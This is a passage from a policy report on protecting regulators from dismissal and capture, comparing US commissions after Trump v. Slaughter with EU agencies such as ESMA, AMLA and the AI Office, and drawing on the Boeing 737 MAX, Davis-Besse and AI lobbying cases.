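These rules can prevent a commission from acting but can't make it act. A President who wanted a regulator to leave an industry alone could dismiss members until it lacked a quorum and then nominate nobody. The harm would depend on what happens when the regulator makes no decision. A new reactor can't operate without a license, so paralysis at the NRC would mostly hurt applicants. If a regulator had to open a case before it could stop a dangerous product, as the AI Office must, paralysis would benefit the companies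 it regulates.

It is even harder for Congress to take back powers it has given away. Gorsuch points out that a President would probably veto a law that reduced his authority, so Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto, even though it gave the powers away with a simple majority.

### What follows for Europe

The ruling has no direct bearing on European law because it depends on a clause in the US Constitution that gives all executive power to one elected President. The EU treaties contain no such clause and divide executive work among the Commission, the agencies and the member states.

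EU law restricts agencies in almost the opposite way. After *Slaughter*, Congress can still give a regulator broad powers, but it generally cannot protect the regulator's leaders from dismissal. The Meroni doctrine limits an EU agency's discretion but does not stop legislators from protecting its leaders, as they already do at some agencies.

The ruling also provides little evidence about whether removal protection improves regulation. The majority did not find that the FTC had performed badly, and it would have reached the same result however well the agency was run. Sotomayor admitted that "neither I, nor the majority, knows with certainty" whether the change will bring the benefits the majority expects. Statistical studies of independent regulators provide better evidence.

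European legislators can learn more from the two dismissals than from the constitutional argument. Statutes protected both Hanson and Cook from removal, and Trump dismissed both. Cook kept her job because judges enforced her protection while her case was pending. A European founding law could set the grounds for dismissal, require notice and a hearing, and let the official stay in office until a court rules. It would also need to specify who approves the agency's budget and draft rules, since the White House gained control over the NRC's rules without dismissing anyone.

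Advocates who cite the NRC as an independent regulator should now say which period they mean. Its record up to 2025 comes from a commission whose members could vote against the President's wishes and keep their jobs. Its later record will eventually allow a comparison, but the NRC lost its independence in practice just as it was rewriting most of its rules, so the effects of the two changes will be hard to separate.

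## Protection from dismissal in the EU, and the evidence that independence improves regulation

EU legislators can protect an agency's head from dismissal, but they have done so unevenly. The chairs of ESMA and AMLA, two financial agencies, can be dismissed only for stated reasons. The directors of EASA and EMA, the aviation and medicines agencies, have no such guarantee. Their main protection is the number of people who must agree to dismiss them.

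### Who appoints and who dismisses

ESMA's chair serves for five years and can serve one more term. The heads of the national securities regulators, who sit on ESMA's Board of Supervisors, draw up a shortlist. The Council appoints a candidate from it after the Parliament has confirmed the choice.

ESMA's founding law, in the version on EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's online law database, contains two rules on dismissing the chair. Under the first, the Council may remove a chair who has committed serious misconduct or no longer meets the independence requirement, but only if the Commission proposes the removal and the Parliament approves it. Under the second, only the Parliament can remove the chair, on "serious grounds", after the Council has consulted the Board of Supervisors and taken a decision. The list of amendments in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) No 1095/2010* (2010) shows that both rules took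 their current form in 2019. A chair could therefore challenge her dismissal by arguing that it followed the wrong rule.

The rule for AMLA is clearer, and Springlex's *Appointment of the Chair of the Authority* (2024) reproduces it. The chair serves for four years, again with one possible extension. The Council may remove her for serious misconduct or if she no longer meets the conditions for the job. It can act on its own initiative, or on a proposal from the Parliament or the General Board, where the national authorities sit. The Commission proposes who becomes chair but cannot propose her removal.

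The Council also needs a larger majority to dismiss AMLA's chair than to appoint her. Under the EU treaties, a qualified majority normally means 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the population. The threshold rises to 20 governments when the Council acts without a Commission proposal, as it does when dismissing the chair. The other full-time members of AMLA's executive board can lose their posts only on the same grounds as the chair, according to Springlex (2024).

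EASA's Management Board chooses the executive director from the Commission's list of candidates. Each member state has one vote on the board and the Commission has two. Under the regulation that EASA reproduces on its website, the board can dismiss the director only if the Commission proposes it and two-thirds of the voting members agree, which means 20 of 29 votes. The regulation names no grounds for dismissal. The members of EASA's appeal board, who hear companies' complaints about its decisions, are better protected because they can lose their posts only on "serious grounds".

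The 2008 version of *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004) similarly allowed EMA's Management Board to remove the executive director on a proposal from the Commission, without stated grounds.

| | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ESMA chair** | Council, after the Parliament confirms | Council and Parliament together | Serious misconduct, loss of independence or other "serious grounds" |
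| **AMLA chair** | Council, after the Parliament approves | Council, with 20 of 27 governments | Serious misconduct or no longer meeting the conditions |
| **EASA director** | Management Board, by two-thirds | Management Board, by two-thirds, if the Commission proposes it | None |
| **EMA director** (2008 rules) | Management Board, on a Commission proposal | Management Board, if the Commission proposes it | None |

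Even without stated grounds for dismissal, EU law entitles a dismissed director to a hearing and written reasons, and she can ask the EU's courts to annul the decision. But a court can more easily decide whether she committed serious misconduct than whether the board had good reasons for losing confidence in her.

Protecting the chair also matters less at ESMA than at AMLA. The heads of the national regulators make most of ESMA's important decisions, and the chair has no vote on many of them. National law largely determines whether a government can replace its own member of ESMA's board. AMLA's executive board consists mostly of full-time members whom the Council appoints and no single government can dismiss, so the protection covers the people who decide cases.

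### The head of the AI Office

The head of the AI Office is a Commission official. Under the EU's staff rules, the Commission can move an official to another post of the same grade if this is in the interest of the service. The head would keep her rank and salary, so the move would not legally be a dismissal.

Suppose a foreign government threatens tariffs over a case against one of its AI companies, and the Commission's leaders want to drop the case. If the head of the AI Office objects, they can overrule or reassign her. If an agency with EASA's rules had the case, the Commission would need the votes of at least 18 member states' representatives to remove the director. Under AMLA's rules, 20 governments would have to agree to accuse the chair of misconduct, or of no longer being fit for the job, and then defend the accusation in court. American Presidents have never needed that much support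 to dismiss a regulator, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* the President can dismiss most regulators at will.

The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but has no equivalent requirement for the AI Office. Zenner and Koomen find this ironic. Their argument that no such duty applies at EU level goes slightly too far, because the treaties require the Commission to be completely independent and forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments. However, those rules only protect the Commission from the member states, and do not protect the AI Office from the Commission.

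### Reappointment as a source of pressure

A regulator who wants a second term may try to please whoever can grant it. Dismissing the heads of EASA or AMLA is difficult, but the Commission can prevent either from serving a second term by not proposing an extension, which requires neither misconduct nor a vote. ESMA's chair depends more on the national regulators, who propose the extension to the Council.

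The Commission also plays a large part in choosing EMA's director. EMA's *Management Board meeting on possible renewal of Executive Director's mandate* reports that the board unanimously recommended a second term for Emer Cooke, whose first was due to end in November 2025. The Commission had asked for the board's view and already favoured keeping her until she reached pension age in May 2027. In March 2026 a Commission official told the board that a panel would soon begin pre-selecting candidates to succeed her, according to minutes published by EMA (2026). There is no sign of a dispute in either case, but if one arose, the Commission could settle it long before anyone proposed a dismissal.

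Members of the European Central Bank's Executive Board serve a single term of eight years and cannot be reappointed. The chair of Zenner and Koomen's proposed Digital Enforcement Agency would instead serve for five years, renewable once, and could lose the post only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions for the post. Zenner and Koomen do not specify who would decide on renewal or removal.

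They take more care over appointments, partly because earlier ones caused trouble. They cite the Commission's alleged attempt to install one of its own officials as the EU's data protection supervisor, and Ireland's choice of a former Meta lobbyist as data protection commissioner. Their plan bars anyone who currently holds political office or a Commission post at the level of head of unit or above, and requires six years in a leading national post. A politician or senior Commission official could avoid the bar by resigning before applying, but a waiting period would prevent this. The required national experience may exclude some of the best-qualified candidates, such as AI Office managers who have spent their careers at the Commission.

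### What the courts have enforced

The Court of Justice has ruled against several governments that removed officials early. The officials worked for national bodies, but EU law protected their independence.

András Jóri began a six-year term as Hungary's data protection supervisor in 2008. Hungary then replaced his office with a new authority and ended his term on 31 December 2011, almost three years early. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the Court of Justice held that this broke the EU's data protection directive, which required supervisors to act with complete independence. The judges reasoned that if a government could cut a term short whenever it liked, a supervisor might comply with its wishes to avoid removal. Hungary could reorganise the office, but it had to respect the existing term. In *Ormaetxea Garai* (2016), the Court applied similar reasoning to Spain, which had dismissed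 the president and a board member of its telecoms regulator early when it merged that body with other regulators. The merger alone could justify the dismissals only if the law contained safeguards for the regulator's independence.

The same reasoning could apply to any regulator, but the ruling in Jóri's case came more than two years after he lost his post, and he did not get it back.

The Court gave quicker and stronger protection in *Rimšēvičs* (2019). In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption bureau arrested Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the central bank, on suspicion of bribery and barred him from his duties. Governors of national central banks in the euro area help to set its interest rates. Under the statute of the European Central Bank (ECB), a country may remove its governor only if the governor is guilty of serious misconduct or no longer meets the conditions for the job. The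 Court treated the ban as a removal and annulled the ban about a year later because Latvia had not supplied enough evidence of misconduct.

In 2023 a Latvian court convicted Rimšēvičs of bribery, and he appealed. The conviction does not show that the 2019 judgment was wrong, because the Court had to rule on the evidence Latvia gave it. But protection from dismissal can also keep a dishonest official in office, at least until there is enough evidence to remove them.

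The EU's courts can also annul a decision about the head of an EU agency if the procedure was faulty. Manufacturing Chemist's *EMA Management Board discusses next steps after Guido Rasi steps down* describes how the EU Civil Service Tribunal annulled the Commission's shortlist for the post of EMA director, and with it the appointment of Guido Rasi, who had been in charge since 2011. Rasi himself had done nothing wrong, and he later won the post again.

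A dismissed head of an AI agency would need a fast ruling, because challenging a dismissal before the EU's courts does not automatically suspend it, although the judges can order a suspension. If they refused, a successor could drop an important case before the judgment. Letting the head stay in office until then would prevent this, with an exception for urgent matters such as suspected bribery.

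### Laws that legislators can change

Agency heads' protection from dismissal comes from ordinary legislation, which the Parliament and a qualified majority of governments can amend if the Commission proposes a change. Court rulings cannot fully remove this weakness.

EU legislators have changed dismissal rules before. EASA's earlier law required three-quarters of the Management Board to agree to a dismissal (*Appointment of senior officials*), but the present law, adopted in 2018, requires two-thirds. Legislators rewrote ESMA's dismissal clause in 2019 and have now replaced the law that governs EMA. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) reports that the new EMA regulation appeared on 3 December 2026 and will mostly apply from December 2028. These were general reforms, and nothing suggests that legislators wanted to remove a particular director, but a future majority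 could use the same procedure to do so.

The ECB is much better protected. Its statute is part of the treaties, so making its leaders easier to dismiss would require a treaty change. Only the Court of Justice can dismiss a member of its Executive Board, and only if the ECB's governing bodies ask it to.

*Commission v Hungary* would be of limited help to the head of an AI agency if EU legislators abolished her post. Hungary had broken an EU directive, but the Parliament and the Council can amend the laws they have made. The treaties themselves require independent supervision of data protection, but they contain no such rule for AI. She might win compensation for the rest of her term, but her claim to keep the job would be weaker.

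Even so, changing the law takes months of public negotiation, whereas the Commission can reassign an official within a day. Legislators could also specify that any change to the rules on terms or dismissal applies only to the next person in the post. A later law could override this, but its supporters would have to explain publicly why they wanted to remove the current head.

### Whether independent regulators do better

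This protection is worthwhile only if it leads to better decisions. Bruegel cites a theoretical argument by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole (2004) that officials who do not face voters are freer to take decisions that benefit society but hurt a particular group. The same freedom also lets an official pursue a mistaken idea for years, so theory alone does not show whether protection improves decisions.

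Bruegel's policy brief summarises the main statistical studies. Fabrizio Gilardi (2002), often cited in this debate, studied why governments create independent regulators, not how well they perform. He scored Western European regulators on formal independence, using features such as the head's term, the rules on dismissal and control of the budget. He found that governments often grant independence to make their policies more credible, since investors trust a promise more if the next government cannot easily break it.

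Christel Koop and Chris Hanretty (2018) provide the most direct evidence. They compared competition authorities in 30 OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies, using a ranking based on observers' opinions of each authority's work. Formally independent authorities ranked higher, and the relationship was statistically strong. Larger authorities also ranked higher, which supports giving the AI Office more staff whether or not it becomes independent.

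Competition authorities are a reasonable comparison for AI enforcement because they investigate large companies that have expensive lawyers and better information than the regulator. But they do not test whether products are dangerous, so the study provides little evidence about that part of an AI regulator's work.

The wider evidence is weaker. Koop and Jordana (2022) reviewed studies of regulators in finance and in utilities such as electricity and telecoms. These studies tended to find either that independence clearly improved results or that it made no significant difference. That is mildly encouraging, because more studies would have found harm if independence usually made regulation worse. But it does not support Bruegel's conclusion that moving enforcement to an independent authority would "greatly improve the quality of enforcement". Bruegel also describes the empirical evidence as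 limited.

### Independence on paper and in practice

A regulator's legal independence can differ greatly from its independence in practice. Suppose the head of a country's energy regulator has a six-year term and the law forbids early dismissal, but every new government asks the head to resign. Every head does so because ministers control who gets the next good job. A researcher who read only the law would give this regulator a high score for independence.

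Tay-Cheng Ma (2010) tried to take this difference into account. According to Bruegel, he found that real independence improved the enforcement of competition and merger law. The benefit disappeared where governments granted independence on paper but kept some political control. Mattia Guidi (2015) confirmed this result.

Research on central banks had already found something similar. In 1992 Alex Cukierman and colleagues measured the legal independence of central banks and how often their governors left office. Greater legal independence went with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where the turnover of governors was a better guide to inflation.

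Politicians can also influence a regulator whose members they cannot dismiss. Bruegel cites a 2020 study by Mihir Mehta and colleagues, which examined mergers in the home districts of powerful members of the US Congress. The mergers received relatively favourable treatment when these politicians sat on committees that oversee competition enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission was one of the two agencies that reviewed such mergers. Its members were still protected from removal at the time, but Congress controlled its budget and could call them to hearings.

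The legal rules still have some use despite these findings. A law against early dismissal gives a head who refuses to resign grounds to go to court, as Rimšēvičs did. But the findings suggest that copying AMLA's clause into an AI agency's founding law would achieve little if the Commission could still control the agency through its budget or the choice of its head.

### Why comparing countries cannot settle the matter

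Countries that create independent regulators differ from others in many ways, and some of these differences may explain their regulators' better results. Suppose there are 20 countries, ten with an excellent civil service and ten with a poor one. Regulators score 8 out of 10 for their work in the first group and 4 in the second, whether or not they are independent. If eight countries in the first group and two in the second have independent regulators, the independent regulators will average 7.2 and the others 4.8.

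Researchers can adjust for the quality of the civil service if they can measure it, but not for differences they have not thought of. Causation may also run the other way, since a government may be more willing to give independence to a regulator that already works well. Gilardi's findings suggest that governments choose independence where they most need credibility, so independent regulators may not be a random sample. The ranking used by Koop and Hanretty may also be biased, because observers who believe in independence may rate independent authorities more generously.

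The studies also use indices of formal independence, such as Gilardi's, that combine dismissal rules with terms of office, budgets and powers. Even if this combination improves regulation, the studies cannot show how much of the improvement comes from protection against dismissal.

### What the American dismissals can add

Comparing the same regulators before and after a change in their protection would give better evidence, and such evidence is starting to emerge in the United States. When President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board was left with two members, and it needs three to decide cases. Except for short periods when courts reinstated her, it could not decide any until the Senate approved new members in December. Its regional staff continued to investigate complaints and hold union elections.

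This large drop in output shows the effect of empty seats more than of lost independence. If the President had replaced Wilcox the same day, the board could have gone on deciding cases, perhaps differently. To detect a change in its decisions, researchers would have to compare similar cases from before and after the dismissal, for example by checking whether the board began to treat companies close to the White House more leniently.

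As at the NRC, researchers would also have to separate the effects of the dismissals from those of other changes around the same time, including staff cuts and an ordinary change of party. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, members of almost every federal commission have faced the same threat of dismissal, so few unaffected commissions remain for comparison. Counting decisions could also mislead, because a regulator that closes 50 easy cases and quietly drops one against a powerful company will appear to be working harder than before.

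## How regulators are captured, and which safeguards work

Regulators whom politicians cannot dismiss may still come to favour the companies they oversee. The right safeguard depends on how the industry influences regulators.

### Concentrated interests

Suppose a new safety rule would cost five AI developers €100 million each and benefit 450 million Europeans by €2 each. The total benefit is €900 million and the total cost is €500 million, so the rule is worth having. But each developer has good reason to spend millions fighting it, while hardly anyone will take the time to defend a benefit of €2.

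In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued from this kind of imbalance that industries usually acquire regulation and have it run for their benefit. He thought established companies would prefer limits on new competitors to cash subsidies, which newcomers would share. In American trucking, the number of licensed interstate carriers had fallen for decades while the freight they hauled grew enormously. More than 5,000 applications for new licenses arrived each year. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new major airline start since 1938.

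Stigler overstated his case, as a retrospective in ProMarket points out. Within about 15 years of his article, Congress had opened trucking to competition and abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, although many of the protected companies objected. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, stress that capture varies in degree and kind, and call the weakness of the evidence an "open secret" among researchers. A regulator can be lenient on one issue and strict on another, so it makes more sense to look for capture in particular decisions than to label a whole agency captured.

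### The price of an honest report

A regulator can also help a company by withholding information. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988; revised version published 1991) models a company, an agency and a legislature. The company knows how cheaply it can operate, and the agency sometimes finds out. The legislature knows only what the agency reports. The agency cannot invent evidence, but it can hide what it finds and claim to have learned nothing. The company then keeps profits that the legislature would otherwise have taken away, so it is willing to pay for the agency's silence.

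Such payments are inefficient, because a bribe may send both sides to prison and an expensive dinner is worth less to an official than it costs the company. Suppose a bad finding about an AI model would cost its developer €100 million, and the developer must spend €4 to give the regulator €1 of benefit. The developer can then offer benefits worth up to €25 million. The regulator is safe from that offer only if it already stands to gain at least €25 million more from honesty than from silence. No public body can pay its staff that much, so good salaries alone cannot prevent capture.

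The required reward is the company's stake divided by its cost of delivering one euro of benefit. With €100 million at stake, tougher penalties that raised this cost from €4 to €20 would cut the required reward from €25 million to €5 million. If the stake also fell to €8 million, a reward of €400,000 would be enough.

Laffont and Tirole's main remedy is to reduce the stake, even though this makes regulation less efficient in other ways. An AI regulator could let developers release models in stages, so that one bad finding would delay only part of a launch. This would not help much with the most serious findings, which ought to stop a release altogether. For those, it would be better to have several people see the evidence, because the company would then have to win over all of them.

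The model also gives a reason not to rely on opposing lobbies to balance each other. Laffont and Tirole add an environmental group that wants the company to produce less. This group also gains when the agency hides information, because the badly informed legislature settles for lower output. Both lobbies make regulation worse, even though they want different things.

### Too much information, and later jobs

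Companies can also overwhelm a regulator with information. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes how American agencies must consider every submission about a proposed rule, however long. Groups with little money eventually stop taking part because they cannot afford experts to read it all, and the agency then hears mainly from the industry. Wagner points out that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist, and even when no company is trying to manipulate them.

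*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examines the US Environmental Protection Agency's rules on toxic air pollution. Before the agency published its proposals, industry had more than 100 times as many recorded contacts with it as public interest groups did. Those groups commented on only about half of the rules. Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, since factory owners know details about their equipment that nobody else does. But officials who hear about every difficulty from the companies that would pay to fix it may start to see the problem as those companies do.

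Hopes of a later job can have a similar effect. De Chiara and Schwarz explain in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* why a company may prefer hiring former officials to paying bribes. A bribe has to stay secret, but a company can hire a friendly former official openly. Officials still in office see this and learn that leniency is rewarded, without any agreement that investigators could discover.

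### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, but Boeing later admitted one of the report's central charges.

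The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. The software relied on one sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes the sensor gave false readings, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

About 1,500 Boeing employees did certification work on the FAA's behalf. Boeing paid and supervised them, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw their work. The FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91.

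In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of the software and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but nobody told the agency.

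In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX, to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. Some FAA test staff knew, but the officials who set pilot training requirements did not, and they agreed to leave the software out. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. In a settlement with the Justice Department in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

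A regulator can be deceived without being captured, and better access to Boeing's test results might have prevented this part of the failure. Other findings look more like capture. FAA managers overruled their own engineers on the protection of the MAX's rudder cables after Boeing objected to a costly change. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of respondents who represented the FAA said they had felt undue pressure.

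The FAA was also slow to act once it knew of the danger. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash happened less than five months after the first.

### Delegation after the crashes

In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to end delegation and do the work itself. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA must now approve the individual manufacturer employees who represent it. Manufacturers must disclose information about safety-critical systems, and the FAA must review their assumptions about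 how pilots will respond before it delegates certain findings. A supervisor who interferes with an employee's work for the FAA can be fined.

The law has had some effect. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing had made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoffs. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for several violations. The FAA said that in one case, a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who represented the agency to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, even though the colleague thought the plane did not meet the standards.

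Boeing also kept its influence in Congress, even after the 2020 law set stricter rules for the FAA. The law required new airliners to have a modern system for alerting pilots to faults, unless the FAA certified them by the end of 2022. Boeing missed the deadline for two versions of the MAX, but after it lobbied for an exemption, Congress granted one in return for other safety improvements.

In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing. The fault was in manufacturing, not design, so the FAA put more inspectors in the factory and limited production to 38 MAX aircraft a month. It had already taken back from Boeing the job of issuing each new aircraft's final safety certificate, for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue the certificates again, but only in alternate weeks. The FAA can compare the two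 sets of inspections, so this is a better test than returning all the work at once. In October 2025 it raised the production limit to 42 a month.

An AI agency may also be short of staff and have to rely on developers' own tests. The MAX case suggests that the agency should at least see failed tests as well as successful ones, be told about late changes, and be able to question the engineers without their managers present.

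### The Davis-Besse reactor

The NRC did not delegate its decisions, but it still came close to allowing a serious accident. In 2001, after cracks appeared around the control rod openings of several American reactors, NRC staff drafted an order requiring the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio to shut down for inspection by the end of the year. Its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown in the spring. The NRC agreed to a compromise date in February 2002.

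In March workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a pineapple through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the high-pressure cooling water. The plant stayed closed for two years. FirstEnergy later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution for misleading the NRC about its earlier inspections.

The NRC's inspector general, an internal watchdog, concluded that officials' wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the delay. He also found that they had in effect demanded proof that the reactor was dangerous, when they should have asked whether they still had reasonable assurance that it was safe. The NRC's chairman rejected the conclusion that cost had influenced the delay. Both men may have been partly right, because officials who believe that a plant is probably safe will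 naturally see a costly shutdown as excessive.

This case weakens the claim that licensing alone puts the burden of proof on the company. FirstEnergy needed a license to start the reactor, but once it was running, shutting it down had an obvious cost, while the danger of running it was uncertain. An AI regulator would face the same pressure to keep a model available once thousands of businesses relied on it.

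### Conflicts of interest in EU agencies

European agencies often depend on outside scientists who also work with industry. In 2012 the European Court of Auditors examined the agencies for aviation, chemicals, medicines and food, and concluded that none of them managed conflicts of interest adequately. It considered the policies of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) more advanced than those of the other two.

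In the same year, EFSA's chair, Diána Bánáti, resigned from its board to take a job at the International Life Sciences Institute, a research organisation funded by food companies. EFSA tightened its rules, but in 2017 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory still counted 46% of EFSA's panel experts as having financial conflicts of interest. Its definition was much broader than EFSA's, which allows some links to industry in areas unrelated to a panel's work. The figure shows how common financial links to industry are, but not how often they changed a panel's opinion.

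Conflicts of interest can also harm a regulated company. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a refusal to authorise a drug for alcohol dependence because an expert whom EMA had consulted had ties to a competing product. If an AI agency asked someone with ties to OpenAI to test a model from Anthropic, the tester might be too harsh. Anthropic could then challenge the decision in court, even if the test was good.

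A complete ban on industry links would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models. The agency could instead let people with such links explain technical points or propose tests, but keep them out of the decision on any company in which they or a competitor had an interest.

### Lobbying, from banks to AI

Thomas Lambert (2019) compared American banks that lobbied with similar banks that did not. Regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement action against the banks that lobbied.

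Lambert found that the banks that lobbied took more risks and performed worse, which counts against the innocent explanation that well-run banks lobby more or explain themselves better. He also used statistical methods meant to separate the effect of lobbying from other differences between banks. These methods cannot rule out every hidden difference, but this is unusually direct evidence that lobbying can affect how regulators enforce the law as well as what the law says.

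There is no comparable measurement for AI, because regulators have decided so few cases. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024, mostly about the United States. In 15 interviews, the experts said that industry gains influence through agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions officials consider. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, and influence through academic research in 10. Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

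The interviewees worried more about weak rules than about rules that shut out competitors, a concern that came up in only three interviews. Critics of regulation such as Dickinson worry more that Google and Facebook will shape the rules to entrench themselves. Both could happen under one law, since a large developer might support licensing that a start-up cannot afford and then lobby to make the tests easy for itself. The interviews predate most enforcement, and the sample excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the findings are more useful for deciding where to look for capture than for estimating how much there is.

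One of the experts told Wei and colleagues that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023 were with industry. AI companies then helped draft the code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts chaired the process, and nearly 1,000 people took part. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs while most other participants had much less chance to speak.

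Birhane, Angius and colleagues say in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that successive drafts weakened the code until protections for human rights became optional. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every provider had to assess, and the third made assessing it optional. The final code still requires providers to assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

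This sequence is consistent with capture but does not prove it. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, capture requires industry influence to have caused a result that harms the public. The drafters may have had their own reasons, such as the difficulty of measuring discrimination in a model before anyone has built a product with it. Meta refused to sign even the final version, so the code was not simply what the largest companies wanted.

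Birhane and colleagues also searched 100 news articles for 27 ways companies can influence regulation, and found 249 instances. The articles covered the AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. The most common arguments were that regulation stifles innovation and that existing rules are red tape. But an argument can serve a company's interests and still be correct. Birhane and colleagues also say they did not try to measure how much capture there is.

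Newer evidence casts some doubt on the idea that AI companies overwhelm officials with research. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as business comments of the same length. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited about 1.7 times as much as the businesses themselves.

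This does not mean that the businesses had less influence. A regulator may give more weight to one claim from OpenAI about its own model than to ten citations from a university, especially if nobody else can check the claim. Companies also meet regulators privately, which leaves no citations to count. Tran and colleagues conclude only that public comments alone do not seem to let the industry control regulators through information.

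### Limits on later jobs

Some of the best evidence that the prospect of a future job influences officials comes from studying patent examiners. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them and to other likely employers. The additional patents seemed to be of lower quality.

But the prospect of a job can make officials stricter. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found that those who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. The results were less favourable for lawyers based in Washington. The effect may depend on whether an employer is looking for skill, which an official can show by winning a case, or for goodwill.

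The usual safeguard is a cooling-off period, during which former officials may not take certain jobs or lobby their old colleagues. In the United States, some of these restrictions apply only above a certain salary. Joseph Kalmenovitz and colleagues found an unusual number of officials earning just below it. In the agencies where this was most common, about a third of the regulators seemed to give up around 5% of their potential pay to avoid the restrictions. These officials also issued fewer rules and less costly ones. The restrictions therefore seem to affect behaviour, but the salary threshold lets some officials avoid them.

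A long ban on all industry work could leave an AI agency with few applicants. A better rule would ban senior staff and case leaders, whatever their salary, from representing any AI developer before the agency for two years, but let them do technical work in the industry. A 2020 US aviation law took this approach by extending a two-year ban on representing companies before the FAA to staff who certify aircraft. Such a rule would make it harder for companies to gain access by hiring former officials, but officials could still hope for a well-paid research job.

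### Disclosure

Publishing officials' meetings and experts' interests costs little and lets outsiders find patterns, such as the 77% of meetings that were with industry. But disclosure works badly when people treat it as if it removed the conflict of interest. In an experiment by Daylian Cain and colleagues (2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not correct for it enough.

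An AI agency should therefore use declarations to decide who may work on a case. It could also publish summaries of its meetings with developers early enough for others to reply before it decides. It could limit the length of submissions to deal with the overload Wagner describes.

### Industry fees

EMA receives about 90% of its income from fees, and EASA more than half. Fees can protect a regulator from politicians who want to weaken it by cutting its budget, but only if the regulator may spend them. The NRC recovers nearly all of its costs from the industry, yet Congress decides how much it can spend.

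A regulator funded by fees may come to depend on the firms that pay the most. Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela studied American banks, whose fees depend on their size, and found that regulators seemed to be more lenient towards banks that paid more. Fees can also come with conditions. When American drug companies began paying for reviews in 1992, the FDA accepted deadlines in return. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed some of the data.

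Very few companies would pay fees to an AI agency. If ten developers each paid a tenth of its budget and one withdrew from the EU over a strict decision, the agency would lose 10% of its income. Legislators could set the fees by formula, make them independent of the agency's decisions, and keep a reserve in the EU budget to replace lost income. With these protections, fees seem better than relying entirely on yearly budget negotiations.

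### New inspectors and second reviewers

Ginger Zhe Jin and Jungmin Lee (2018) found that inspectors new to a Florida restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than inspectors returning for a second visit. Part of the reason seemed to be that newcomers looked with fresh eyes. The NRC already limits how long its resident inspectors can stay at one plant. An AI agency could regularly change who leads the examination of each developer, while keeping some of the other staff in place to retain their knowledge of the developer's models.

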